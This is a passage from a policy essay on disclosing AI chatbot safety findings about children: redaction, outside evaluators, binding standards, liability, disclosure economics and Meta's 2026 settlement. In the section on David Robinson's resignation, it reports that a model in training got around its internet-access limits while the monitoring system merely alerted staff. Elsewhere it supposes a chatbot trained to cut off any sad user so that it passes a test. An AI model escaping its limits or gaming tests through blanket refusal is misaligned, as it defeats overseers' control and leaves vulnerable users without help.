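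Competitors can't use the failure rate to build a chatbot, but it may help them sell one, and "commercially sensitive" is a loose enough phrase to cover that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting a company remove commercially sensitive material, security details, legally privileged material and other parties' confidences from an outside evaluator's report, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar rule. The rule is sensible, but a failure rate of 66.8% on child sexual exploitation is both unfavourable and commercially sensitive. A company's lawyers could easily justify removing it on commercial grounds, so the rule's effect depends a good deal on who applies it.

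Secrecy about safety also does harm that secrecy about, say, chip purchases doesn't. If one company discovers how to stop its chatbot from drifting into romance with a child, children benefit most when every competitor copies it. The Tech Coalition itself says that transparency lets companies learn from one another about new risks and how to reduce them. It offers its own meetings as one place to do this, but those help only its members. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, found that researchers at AI companies read competitors' public reports to learn how they handle practical safety problems, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Cotra, who works at METR, was writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI, but a team trying to make a chatbot safer for teenagers would have the same difficulty.

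Lawyers also worry that once a company shares an incident report or board minutes with an outside reviewer, a court may be able to compel their disclosure, as Charnock and colleagues point out. This can make companies reluctant to share such documents even in confidence. The public may have less reason to sympathise, since the Meta report came out through this sort of compelled disclosure.

### What the law prevents testers from showing

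CSAM is the one case in which a company may be legally unable to show what it found. Testers instead use lawful requests and scenarios that are close enough to the illegal ones to show whether the safeguards work. The Tech Coalition acknowledges that this limits what testing can reveal. Sometimes a test accidentally produces illegal material, and the company then has to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children or another authority.

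Companies' reports of AI-generated images can mislead people. Someone who reads that a company reported 200 images may imagine 200 offenders, even though the company's own testers generated some of the images and no user saw those. The Tech Coalition wants companies to report testers' images separately from users' images, and has written a reporting template that does so.

A company can still publish how often its chatbot failed on the lawful substitutes, but readers need to know that it used substitutes. A chatbot that refuses every lawful test request might still comply with an illegal one that nobody was allowed to try, so a failure rate of zero is less reassuring here than it would be for self-harm. The legal limits are a reason both to publish more explanation with the figure and to change the law. The Tech Coalition asks policymakers to allow clearly defined safety testing.

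### Between silence and full publication

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure for an outside review: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They were writing about evaluators who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access, and mainly about how companies use AI internally. The same four options work for tests of how chatbots treat users, whether outsiders or the company's own staff run them. The options differ in who can check what.

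| What the public gets | What a regulator can check | What a parent can check | What a researcher can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only what it has the power to demand, if it knows to ask | Nothing | Only what their own tests of the product show |
| A statement that a review took place | Who reviewed what and when, so it knows which report to ask for | That somebody looked, but not what they found | Which companies have had reviews, and how often |
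| A summary | Whether the company has promised to fix the main failures, and by when | Whether the product has a known fault and whether the company has fixed it | Whether the review covered the right harms, but not whether its conclusions follow |
| A detailed report | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions and the repairs | Little more than in the summary, unless someone explains it | Whether the method was sound, and whether a similar test gives a similar result |

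A regulator might receive the full findings in confidence, regardless of how much is made public. Otherwise, it has to rely on the public version.

The statement that a review took place is the riskiest of these for parents, because it sounds better than it is. Charnock and colleagues warn that it could create a false sense of security. In June 2025 Meta could have truthfully announced that it had tested a chatbot for child sexual exploitation, and many parents would have found that reassuring.

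A summary would be enough for most parents if it included the important findings. But the company and the evaluator may disagree about which findings those are. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss, an incident that a company might want to omit because it did no harm, even though it revealed a serious weakness. If Meta is right that it never launched its chatbot, the 2025 test was a near miss. Meta could have argued that a cancelled product didn't belong in a summary of its products' safety, and the public would have lost some useful information about which problems Meta's testers catch and how serious those problems can be.

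Detailed reports take longer to prepare and carry more risk of exposing something dangerous or private. Charnock and colleagues still recommend them at least quarterly, along with a separate response in which the company lists the recommendations it will adopt and explains why it is rejecting any others. Companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) have already promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures publicly.

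Some agreements might also contain an exit clause, which would let the company block publication of the findings as long as the public still learned the review's purpose and dates. A company would have most reason to use the clause when the findings were worst, so the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is. A well-informed reader might take a missing report as a bad sign, but couldn't tell whether the problem was a dangerous chatbot or a dispute over trade secrets. Most parents would never notice that a report was missing. Charnock and colleagues accept that an exit clause might persuade reluctant companies to let evaluators in, but they still want guarantees that companies can't block findings. This seems right for products that children use, because a review that the company can suppress protects parents no more than the company's own unpublished tests do.

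### When the company holds the black pen

Redaction is a milder power, since the company removes some passages but the rest is still published. The harm depends partly on whether readers know what is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it notes. Readers who trust METR therefore need not worry about the other redactions.

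METR's next report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

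METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but added that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. An evaluator with confidential access can therefore tell the public that a company may have missed a warning sign, even when it can't show all of the evidence.

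Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views and tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, but conceded that perfect openness is impossible. METR's own report on a security incident involving OpenAI's models explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He granted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but said Anthropic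 could still show them to the committee in confidence, and asked for an unredacted copy by 11 December.

Byrne was asking for the full findings to go to a body with a duty to scrutinise them, which is what selective disclosure is supposed to provide. Anthropic had an unusually strong commercial reason to refuse, because the evidence concerned how to develop AI faster. A company that refused to show a regulator how its chatbot answers suicidal teenagers would find it much harder to explain how a competitor could benefit from that information.

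## The case for outside testing and binding duties instead

Suppose an AI company gives a regulator its complete, unredacted red-team record and publishes a clear summary for parents. Even if the record shows that the chatbot romances 13-year-olds, the company can keep offering it to them unless another law stops it. This is the main complaint of people who think disclosure, public or confidential, is too weak a remedy. They want someone other than the company to test the product, and a law or court order requiring the company to act on the results.

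### Pajamas, hairdryers and chatbots

Children's pajamas sold in the United States have to meet a federal flammability standard. A company can't sell pajamas that fail it, even if the label discloses the test results. Under a 2008 law, an approved outside laboratory also has to test most children's products before they go on sale. Reed (2026) complained in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* that chatbots enter children's lives with less attention to safety than pajamas get. Reed works for Common Sense Media, the non-profit whose Youth AI Safety Institute rates chatbots.

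The comparison appeals to people who think safety reports leave too much to parents. A father buying pajamas doesn't need to know anything about fabric, because the pajamas have to meet a safety standard. A father relying on a red-team report has to find it, interpret it, and then enforce his decision against a teenager who can download a different app in a minute. The report doesn't protect his child if he never sees it, while a standard protects children even when their parents are inattentive.

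Reed supports the argument with figures from product safety. Within a decade of the Consumer Product Safety Commission testing pajamas for fire resistance, deaths from fires involving children's clothing fell from one a week to two a year. After Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, toughened its hairdryer standard in the early 1990s, hairdryer electrocutions fell from about 13 a year to one in seven years.

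These are before-and-after figures from an advocate, and Reed cites no study that separates the effect of the standards from other changes. While the pajama deaths fell, more American homes were getting smoke alarms and adults were smoking less. The hairdryer figures are harder to attribute to other causes, because the new standard required a device that cuts the power when the dryer falls into water.

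Reed's examples also support different policies. The law required the pajama standard, while the hairdryer standard came from a private organisation and wasn't legally binding at the time. His other example is the crash-test ratings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute, which insurers fund, tests cars and publishes the results, but carmakers are free to ignore a bad one. If those ratings made cars safer, as Reed believes, they are evidence for publishing test results as long as an outsider runs the tests.

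Common Sense Media's institute follows the crash-test model. Reed described its work as "evaluation, not regulation" and left governments to write and enforce the rules. The institute's backers include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so a parent might question its independence. It still went on to give OpenAI's teen product its harshest verdict, but that verdict did not require OpenAI to do anything.

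A binding standard for chatbots would be harder to write than one for children's sleepwear. To test sleepwear, a laboratory holds a small flame to fabric samples for three seconds, and the charred part may average no more than seven inches. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent test for how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager. A regulator would have to decide which conversations to test, who grades them and how many failures are too many. It would also have to decide which changes require a new test, because a company can retrain a chatbot overnight after it has passed.

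Some manufacturers met the pajama standard by treating the fabric with a flame retardant called Tris. In January 1977 the scientists Arlene Blum and Bruce Ames warned in the journal Science that Tris might cause cancer, and the government banned it from children's clothing that spring. A chatbot company facing a strict self-harm test could make a similar mistake by training the chatbot to end any conversation in which a user sounds sad. The chatbot would pass easily, but it would also cut off a teenager who needed help. A good standard would therefore have to test whether the chatbot helps people as well as whether it harms them, and the regulator would have to revise it when companies found bad ways to pass.

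### Making companies pay for harm

The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology design, would rely more on the courts. Its *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* responded to Steven Adler's essay asking OpenAI for regular reports on mental-health risks. It argued that the underlying problem is competition, which gives every company a reason to cut corners whatever its staff intend. Voluntary promises can't fix that, because a company that keeps an expensive promise may fall behind one that doesn't.

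The Center's remedy is product liability, which lets someone hurt by a defective product sue the manufacturer for damages. In many US states, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts in design cases often ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. A mother suing a chatbot company might argue that it could have designed the chatbot to end romantic role-play as soon as her son gave his age. If such lawsuits are likely to succeed, a manager deciding whether to delay a launch has to weigh their cost against the lost sales.

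Liability doesn't require an agency to set a pass mark, which makes it attractive for a product that changes so quickly. The Center credits the same principle with making cars, food and medicine safer, but those products also have to meet government standards, and the Center doesn't try to separate the two effects. Another drawback is that a family can usually sue only after someone has been hurt. The family also has to show that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult if the teenager was already unhappy.

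The family will also need evidence, and most of it is in the company's files, as it was in the Raine case. Liability depends on what lawyers can obtain through discovery, so it can't entirely replace disclosure.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led transparency work on the safety team. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks from its models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

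A safety employee who quit OpenAI wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. The sycophantic version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 fits this description.

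Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with slow planning and layers of backup, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of his essay.

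The same summary describes an incident in which a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. The Raine family's lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's alerts led to no action. Disclosing how often such a system raises alerts doesn't ensure that any action follows.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". A spokesperson said the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, Constantin reported. OpenAI had just shelved a model that failed its own safety tests. That counts in its favour, but the decision was voluntary.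 Supporters of binding duties want the company to have to withhold the next model that fails, even if it is behind its competitors and would rather sell the model.

Robinson's essay supports outside testing and binding duties less fully than the comparison with nuclear plants might suggest. He was writing mainly about very powerful systems escaping human control, and a company could prevent that and still sell a chatbot that makes lonely teenagers lonelier. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he also thought that regulations and new laws would not be enough, because he blamed the company's culture. An inspector can check whether a company ran a test more easily than whether anyone there would have delayed a launch over the result.

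His experience is stronger evidence than his proposals. He oversaw 12 safety reports, so if such reports made a company careful, he should have been among the first to notice. His view is one person's judgment, and OpenAI disputes it. The launches might also have been worse without the reports.

Aviation, one of Robinson's models, combines binding rules with extensive disclosure. An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified the design, and when one crashes, government investigators publish a detailed account of what went wrong. Trial and error has some role even in aviation, and probably a larger one for chatbots, because emotional dependence can take months to develop and testers can't imitate it well in a short test.

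### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

Economists have studied whether disclosure changes what sellers do, mostly in fields where the results are easier to measure than for chatbots. In the most famous example, Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene in January 1998, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display their grade cards, while others made it voluntary at first.

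Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California before and after the change. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), they found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. They also found that customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't account for the whole improvement in health, so restaurants had probably become cleaner. For years this was the best evidence that a simple disclosure could make a product safer.

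In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined Jin and Leslie's study with more hospital data and with records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the 20% fall did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began. As it faded, illness fell just as much in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading as it did in Los Angeles, so Jin and Leslie had apparently attributed to the grade cards a decline that came from the end of the outbreak.

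The separate finding that inspection scores rose is less impressive if inspectors had become more generous. Ho's earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge*, found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego held an A. An inspector who knows that a B will hurt a restaurant's business may be reluctant to give one. A company's staff would have a stronger motive for leniency when grading their own chatbot for publication.

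Surgeons' report cards had a more worrying effect. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjustment was imperfect, so surgeons could improve their scores by avoiding the sickest patients as well as by operating better. Anyone who looked only at patients who had the operation might mistake this avoidance for better surgery.

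David Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem in *Is More Information Better?*, also published in 2003. Surgeons can choose whom they operate on but not who has a heart attack, so the economists used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to follow elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. They then compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. After the report cards, bypass operations went to healthier patients than before, sicker patients had worse outcomes, and treatment cost more overall. The economists concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

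Other researchers have reached more favorable conclusions. Eric Peterson and colleagues found in 1998 that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide. They also found no sign that elderly New Yorkers were losing access to the operation. But they measured death rates only among people who had surgery, so their results don't fully resolve the question Dranove and colleagues asked about everyone who might have needed it.

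Patients hardly used the report cards. When Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed 474 bypass patients in Pennsylvania, only 12% had known before surgery that the state's guide existed. Fewer than 1% knew their surgeon's or hospital's rating and said it had mattered much to their choice. Some surgeons paid attention, though. In *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013), Jonathan Kolstad found that the state's surgeons responded about four times as strongly to learning how they compared with their colleagues as to the prospect of gaining or losing business. Engineers at AI companies might respond the same way to a table showing that a competitor's chatbot is safer for children, even if no parent reads it.

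In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made a much broader case against disclosure. They argued that compulsory disclosure usually fails, whether it concerns mortgages, medical consent or privacy, because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right facts, the company must provide them properly, and the reader must notice them, understand them and then decide well. If each of those five steps worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work together about 17% of the time. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubted that simpler forms would help much, because the decisions themselves are complicated and people already receive far more disclosures than they can read.

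This is a strong argument against expecting parents to study red-team findings, but a weaker one against giving the findings to experts. Richard Craswell, another law professor, objected in 2013 to judging disclosures only by whether consumers understand them. A company that must disclose a flaw may fix it first, which helps even people who never read the disclosure.

AI chatbots share some of the conditions of each case, but they lack most of what made restaurant grades promising.

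| Condition | Los Angeles restaurants | Heart surgeons | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures quality | County inspectors | The state, from hospital data | Usually the company |
| Is the measure the same for everyone? | Yes | Yes, with an adjustment for patients' illness | No |
| Can the seller make its own score look better without improving? | Somewhat, if inspectors are lenient | Yes, by avoiding very sick patients | Yes, by choosing easier tests |
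| Does the customer see the result when choosing? | Yes, at the entrance | Rarely | Rarely, and the customer may be a child |
| Is it easy to go elsewhere? | Yes | Often not | Yes, unless the user is attached to the chatbot |

The surgeons' case is the closer match. A company can choose its tests much more freely than a surgeon can choose patients, and it can turn away difficult users, for instance by making its chatbot refuse to discuss self-harm at all. This is a good reason to have outsiders design the tests, but it doesn't show that binding duties would work better, because a company can also game a test it is legally required to pass.

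### The Meta settlement of August 2026

Social media offers the nearest thing to a working model of a binding duty. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reported that Meta reached an agreement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on 26 August 2026, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, California. Texas settled separately. The states had accused Meta of designing features that encouraged children to use its platforms excessively, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement the same day, which made it enforceable in court.

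Most of the settlement's terms specify how the product must work. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must also hide the number of likes from these users and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Parents benefit from these terms even if they have never heard of the settlement. An outsider with the right records can also check whether Meta complies with them, which is harder to do for its promise to "maintain, review, and improve" its existing safety measures for teenagers.

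That outsider is an independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must choose together. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the auditor can question Meta's staff, examine its systems, raw data and internal documents, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

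Swift (2026), writing for the legal news service MLex, described the auditor as central to enforcing the settlement and noted that New Mexico had failed to get one in its own case. However, the auditor can see only records outside attorney-client privilege, so a study that Meta's lawyers commissioned to give legal advice might stay hidden. IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement* reported that the auditor will serve for only five years, while JURIST reported that most of the obligations last for ten. Meta would then spend the last five years without the person best placed to notice violations.

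The public gets summaries of the auditor's findings. The states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so parents won't be able to judge the risks for themselves, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix. The settlement combines a binding duty with selective disclosure, since the auditor sees the records, the attorneys general see the reports, and parents have to trust the attorneys general. This seems reasonable for parents who would never have read the reports, but it is less satisfactory for researchers who want to know whether Meta has imposed the restrictions and also whether they reduce harm.

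Meta says it will also set up an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent. This could help answer the researchers' question, although teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't, and the most troubled might be the least willing. Arturo Béjar, the Meta whistleblower, also wanted the company to have "effectiveness obligations", with someone outside Meta measuring how much harm young people experience. Nobody can yet say how well the settlement works, because Meta has until late February 2027 to make the product changes.

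The money might not deter a company of Meta's size, and the court's continuing power to enforce the terms may matter more. The agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion, of which about $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, so the maximum is about one month's revenue, and Meta has ten years to pay it.

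Critics of disclosure also can't treat the settlement as a pure alternative to it because, as the privacy group EPIC pointed out, the states' case relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, obtained through discovery. Without Meta's own findings, the states would have had much less to bargain with.

The settlement does not appear to cover chatbots. California's announcement describes changes to Facebook and Instagram without mentioning chatbots, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also describes an agreement about those two platforms. A teenager who talks to a Meta chatbot inside Instagram would presumably run into the two-hour limit, but the limit wouldn't restrict what the chatbot says before then. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement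 nevertheless put AI developers "on notice" that they can't spend five to seven years working out how to treat young users.

For now, the New Mexico order restricts what Meta's chatbots may say to minors but provides no monitor, while Meta's settlement provides an auditor but, in the terms announced, no rule about chatbots.

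## Does disclosure discourage companies from testing?

Anyone who enforces a rule about chatbots will need test results, and companies currently run most of the tests. If a duty to publish makes them run fewer, regulators and parents could know less than they do today. The Tech Coalition's worry that people will misread the counts is one form of this objection. Economists raise a stronger form, because it applies even when everyone reads the results correctly.

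### Why a company might prefer not to know

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) sets out the argument as a mathematical model. A company sells a product that may harm its buyers. At first the company doesn't know how harmful the product is, but it can pay for a test to find out. The test costs some companies more than others. Buyers know how much harm such products do on average, but they can't see whether a particular company has tested.

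A company that tests has to publish whatever it finds if disclosure is mandatory, but if disclosure is voluntary, it will publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers expect this, so they become warier of any company that publishes nothing. But some of these companies never ran a test and can't prove that they didn't, so buyers can't tell them apart from companies that are hiding bad results.

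More companies will pay for a test when they don't have to publish the result. A company that tests can keep a bad result private. If it doesn't test, buyers will still suspect it of hiding one, whereas under mandatory disclosure they would know that a silent company had no result to hide.

This depends on outsiders being unsure which companies have tested. In a well-known 1981 model by the economist Sanford Grossman, every seller knows the quality of its own product. The best of the silent sellers then has a reason to disclose, followed by the next best, until only the worst are silent and everyone knows it. AI companies are somewhere between the two models. A parent can be fairly sure that Meta has tested its chatbots for something, but not that it has tested how they answer a 13-year-old who mentions suicide.

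### A worked example

Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and its value to different buyers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. It is equally likely to be harmless or to do each buyer 0.4 worth of harm. If buyers expect harm *h*, each will buy only if the product is worth more to them than the price *p* plus *h*. The share who buy is therefore 1 − *p* − *h*, and the company's profit per potential buyer is *p*(1 − *p* − *h*). Its profit is highest when it charges (1 − *h*)/2, which earns it (1 − *h*)²/4 per potential buyer.

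Before any test, buyers expect the average harm of 0.2, and the company earns 0.8²/4, or 0.16. The company earns 0.25 if buyers learn that the product is harmless and 0.09 if they learn that the harm is 0.4.

| What the company does | Profit if the product is harmless | Profit if it is harmful | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Tests and must publish | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
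| Tests and may stay silent | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.205 |

The test raises expected profit by 0.01 for a company that must publish and by 0.045 for one that may stay silent. The table assumes that buyers still expect a harm of 0.2 from a silent company. Once buyers become suspicious of silence, a company that hasn't tested earns less than 0.16, so a company free to stay silent gains at least 0.045 by testing.

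Now suppose the test costs 0.012. If everyone learned the result, the company would earn 0.01 in extra profit and buyers would gain 0.005, because they would buy more of the product when it is harmless and less when it isn't. The total gain to society is 0.015, so the test is worth running. A company that may stay silent runs it, but a company that must publish does not, because it would spend 0.012 to earn 0.01.

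More testing doesn't always leave people better off, though. If every company can afford the test, they all run it, buyers realise that silence means a bad result, and society comes out 0.003 ahead. If only half can afford it, buyers can't tell a company that is hiding a bad result from one that never tested, so they buy too much from the first and too little from the second. The total benefit per potential buyer, after paying for the tests, is then 0.239, compared with 0.240 under mandatory disclosure, when nobody tests. The difference is tiny, but because it favours mandatory disclosure, this arithmetic doesn't settle the matter.

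Polinsky and Shavell found the same ambiguity. In one of their examples, there is an 80% chance that the product is the safer of two kinds, and mandatory disclosure gives the better result, 0.79 against 0.70. When they lower that chance to 25% and change nothing else, voluntary disclosure gives the better result, 0.163 against 0.15. They couldn't find a simple way to tell in advance which rule would be better. Shavell had concluded in a 1994 paper that mandatory disclosure was always better. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006), an earlier version of their article, explains that he reached this result because he assumed that sellers capture the whole benefit of what they learn. So the model shows that a duty to publish can reduce testing, but not that the duty does more harm than good.

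### When the company pays for the harm

These results assume that the company doesn't pay for the harm it causes, but Polinsky and Shavell found that they also hold under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it was careless. In their model, every company takes just enough care to avoid liability, so buyers still bear the losses and want to know the risk.

The answer changes under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. If the payment fully covers the harm, buyers have no reason to care how risky the product is. A bad test result then doesn't reduce sales, so the company gains nothing by hiding it, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. The company still has some reason to test, because knowing what it will have to pay helps it set the right price.

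A company may even want to publish bad news if users can reduce the harm by being careful and the law expects them to be. Under those conditions, a chatbot company that found its product became riskier after two hours of role-play would want to tell parents.

In practice, families are far from fully compensated. No payment makes up for a child's death, and many people who are harmed never sue or can't prove their claim. Tougher liability would bring companies closer to the strict-liability case, but parents would still have good reasons to want the findings.

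### Repairs, children and compulsory tests

The model's most important omission is repair. In the model, a company that learns its product is harmful can only change the price. Red teams exist largely so that engineers can fix the problems the teams find.

Suppose the company in the example can remove the harm for 0.10 and prove it has done so. A company that must publish would rather pay for the repair and earn 0.15 than publish the bad result and earn 0.09. The option to repair raises its gain from testing from 0.01 to 0.04, so it now runs the test costing 0.012 that it previously turned down. A company that may stay silent also runs the test. But if few others test and buyers infer little from silence, it can earn almost 0.16 by leaving the product harmful and saying nothing, compared with 0.15 by repairing it. In that case, the company tests under either rule but makes the repair only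 if it must publish.

The repair would make sense for both companies if it cost less, and for neither if it cost much more. Nobody has good figures for what it costs to stop a chatbot from having romantic conversations with children. Still, critics of disclosure who rely on the model should explain why it applies to a product whose maker can change it in a few days.

Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the buyer suffers the harm and thinks sensibly about the risk. A 14-year-old who downloads a free chatbot without telling anyone doesn't fit this description, and neither do parents who have never heard of the app. If users ignore the findings, publishing them doesn't directly protect anyone, but the company doesn't lose sales, so the model's reason for not testing disappears. OpenAI kept adding users after it published its alarming mental-health estimates, which suggests that losing customers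 is not the biggest risk for AI companies.

Governments could also require the test itself. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require companies to disclose the results, since companies couldn't avoid disclosure by not testing. They doubt that regulators know enough to regulate testing well. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to check whether a mattress resists fire, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

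A chatbot regulator would leave similar gaps. It could require every company to run 1,000 test conversations about self-harm before a launch, but a company could comply by sending 1,000 blunt requests. Tests that only a clinician would think of would remain optional. Even so, an imperfect duty to test removes the worst outcome in the model, in which nobody tests.

Drug companies have to run trials before they can sell a drug, and they have to report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration. The 2006 version of Polinsky and Shavell's article cites an industry figure of $51.3 billion for research and development in 2005, most of it for testing. Disclosure hasn't stopped drug companies from testing, but they have little choice, since they can't sell a drug without trials.

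The low cost of some tests is another reason to doubt that lost sales explain much. In the model, a test always has some value to a company that must publish, so a cheap enough test gets done under either rule. Steven Adler put the cost of a sycophancy test at under $10. A company would turn down a $10 test only if it expected to be worse off for knowing the result. A court can make a company worse off for knowing, which buyers in the model can't do.

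### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

The best evidence on whether disclosure discourages testing comes from lawsuits over social media, and it concerns research on users more than red teaming. On 23 October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled on four internal Meta documents in the District of Columbia's case against the company over harm to young users. Meta had handed them over in discovery, then demanded them back, saying they contained legal advice. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of similar lawsuits in a federal court in California.

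The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes four documents. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research. The lawyers feared that government investigators could use those parts, which showed that Meta knew about teenagers' "developmental vulnerability". In the third, researchers discussed the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerns a presentation for executives about harmful content that teenagers see. The judge noted that the lawyers' advice included the words "remove", "block" and "limit".

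Attorney-client privilege normally protects such conversations. But under the crime-fraud exception, it doesn't cover advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime, a fraud or certain other kinds of misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice in order to obscure its liability, and she ordered it to hand over the documents. Probable cause is a low standard, and Williams wrote in a footnote that she had not been asked to decide whether Meta had committed misconduct by acting on the advice.

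Meta denied wrongdoing. A spokesperson said, "These were routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions," and added that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025). Williams refused Meta's request to reconsider, saying that the company couldn't use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, 2026).

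Two California courts then disagreed with her about the same four documents. On 12 January 2026 Peter Kang, the federal magistrate judge handling discovery in the California cases, found that the exception didn't apply. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his reasoning that advice to destroy evidence would lose its protection, but that here the earlier versions still existed. Staff had discussed rewording a proposal for a study called MYST but "ultimately" hadn't done so. Lawyers had also suggested edits to a set of slides, and the slides did change, but Meta had kept the old ones. The court ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions so that the other side could compare them.

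Three days later a state court in Los Angeles went further and held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in the litigation.

Kang ruled again on 18 May, in an order unsealed in June. State attorneys general wanted the messages in which in-house lawyers had urged changes to a slide deck. Kang kept the messages private but told Meta to produce the original deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

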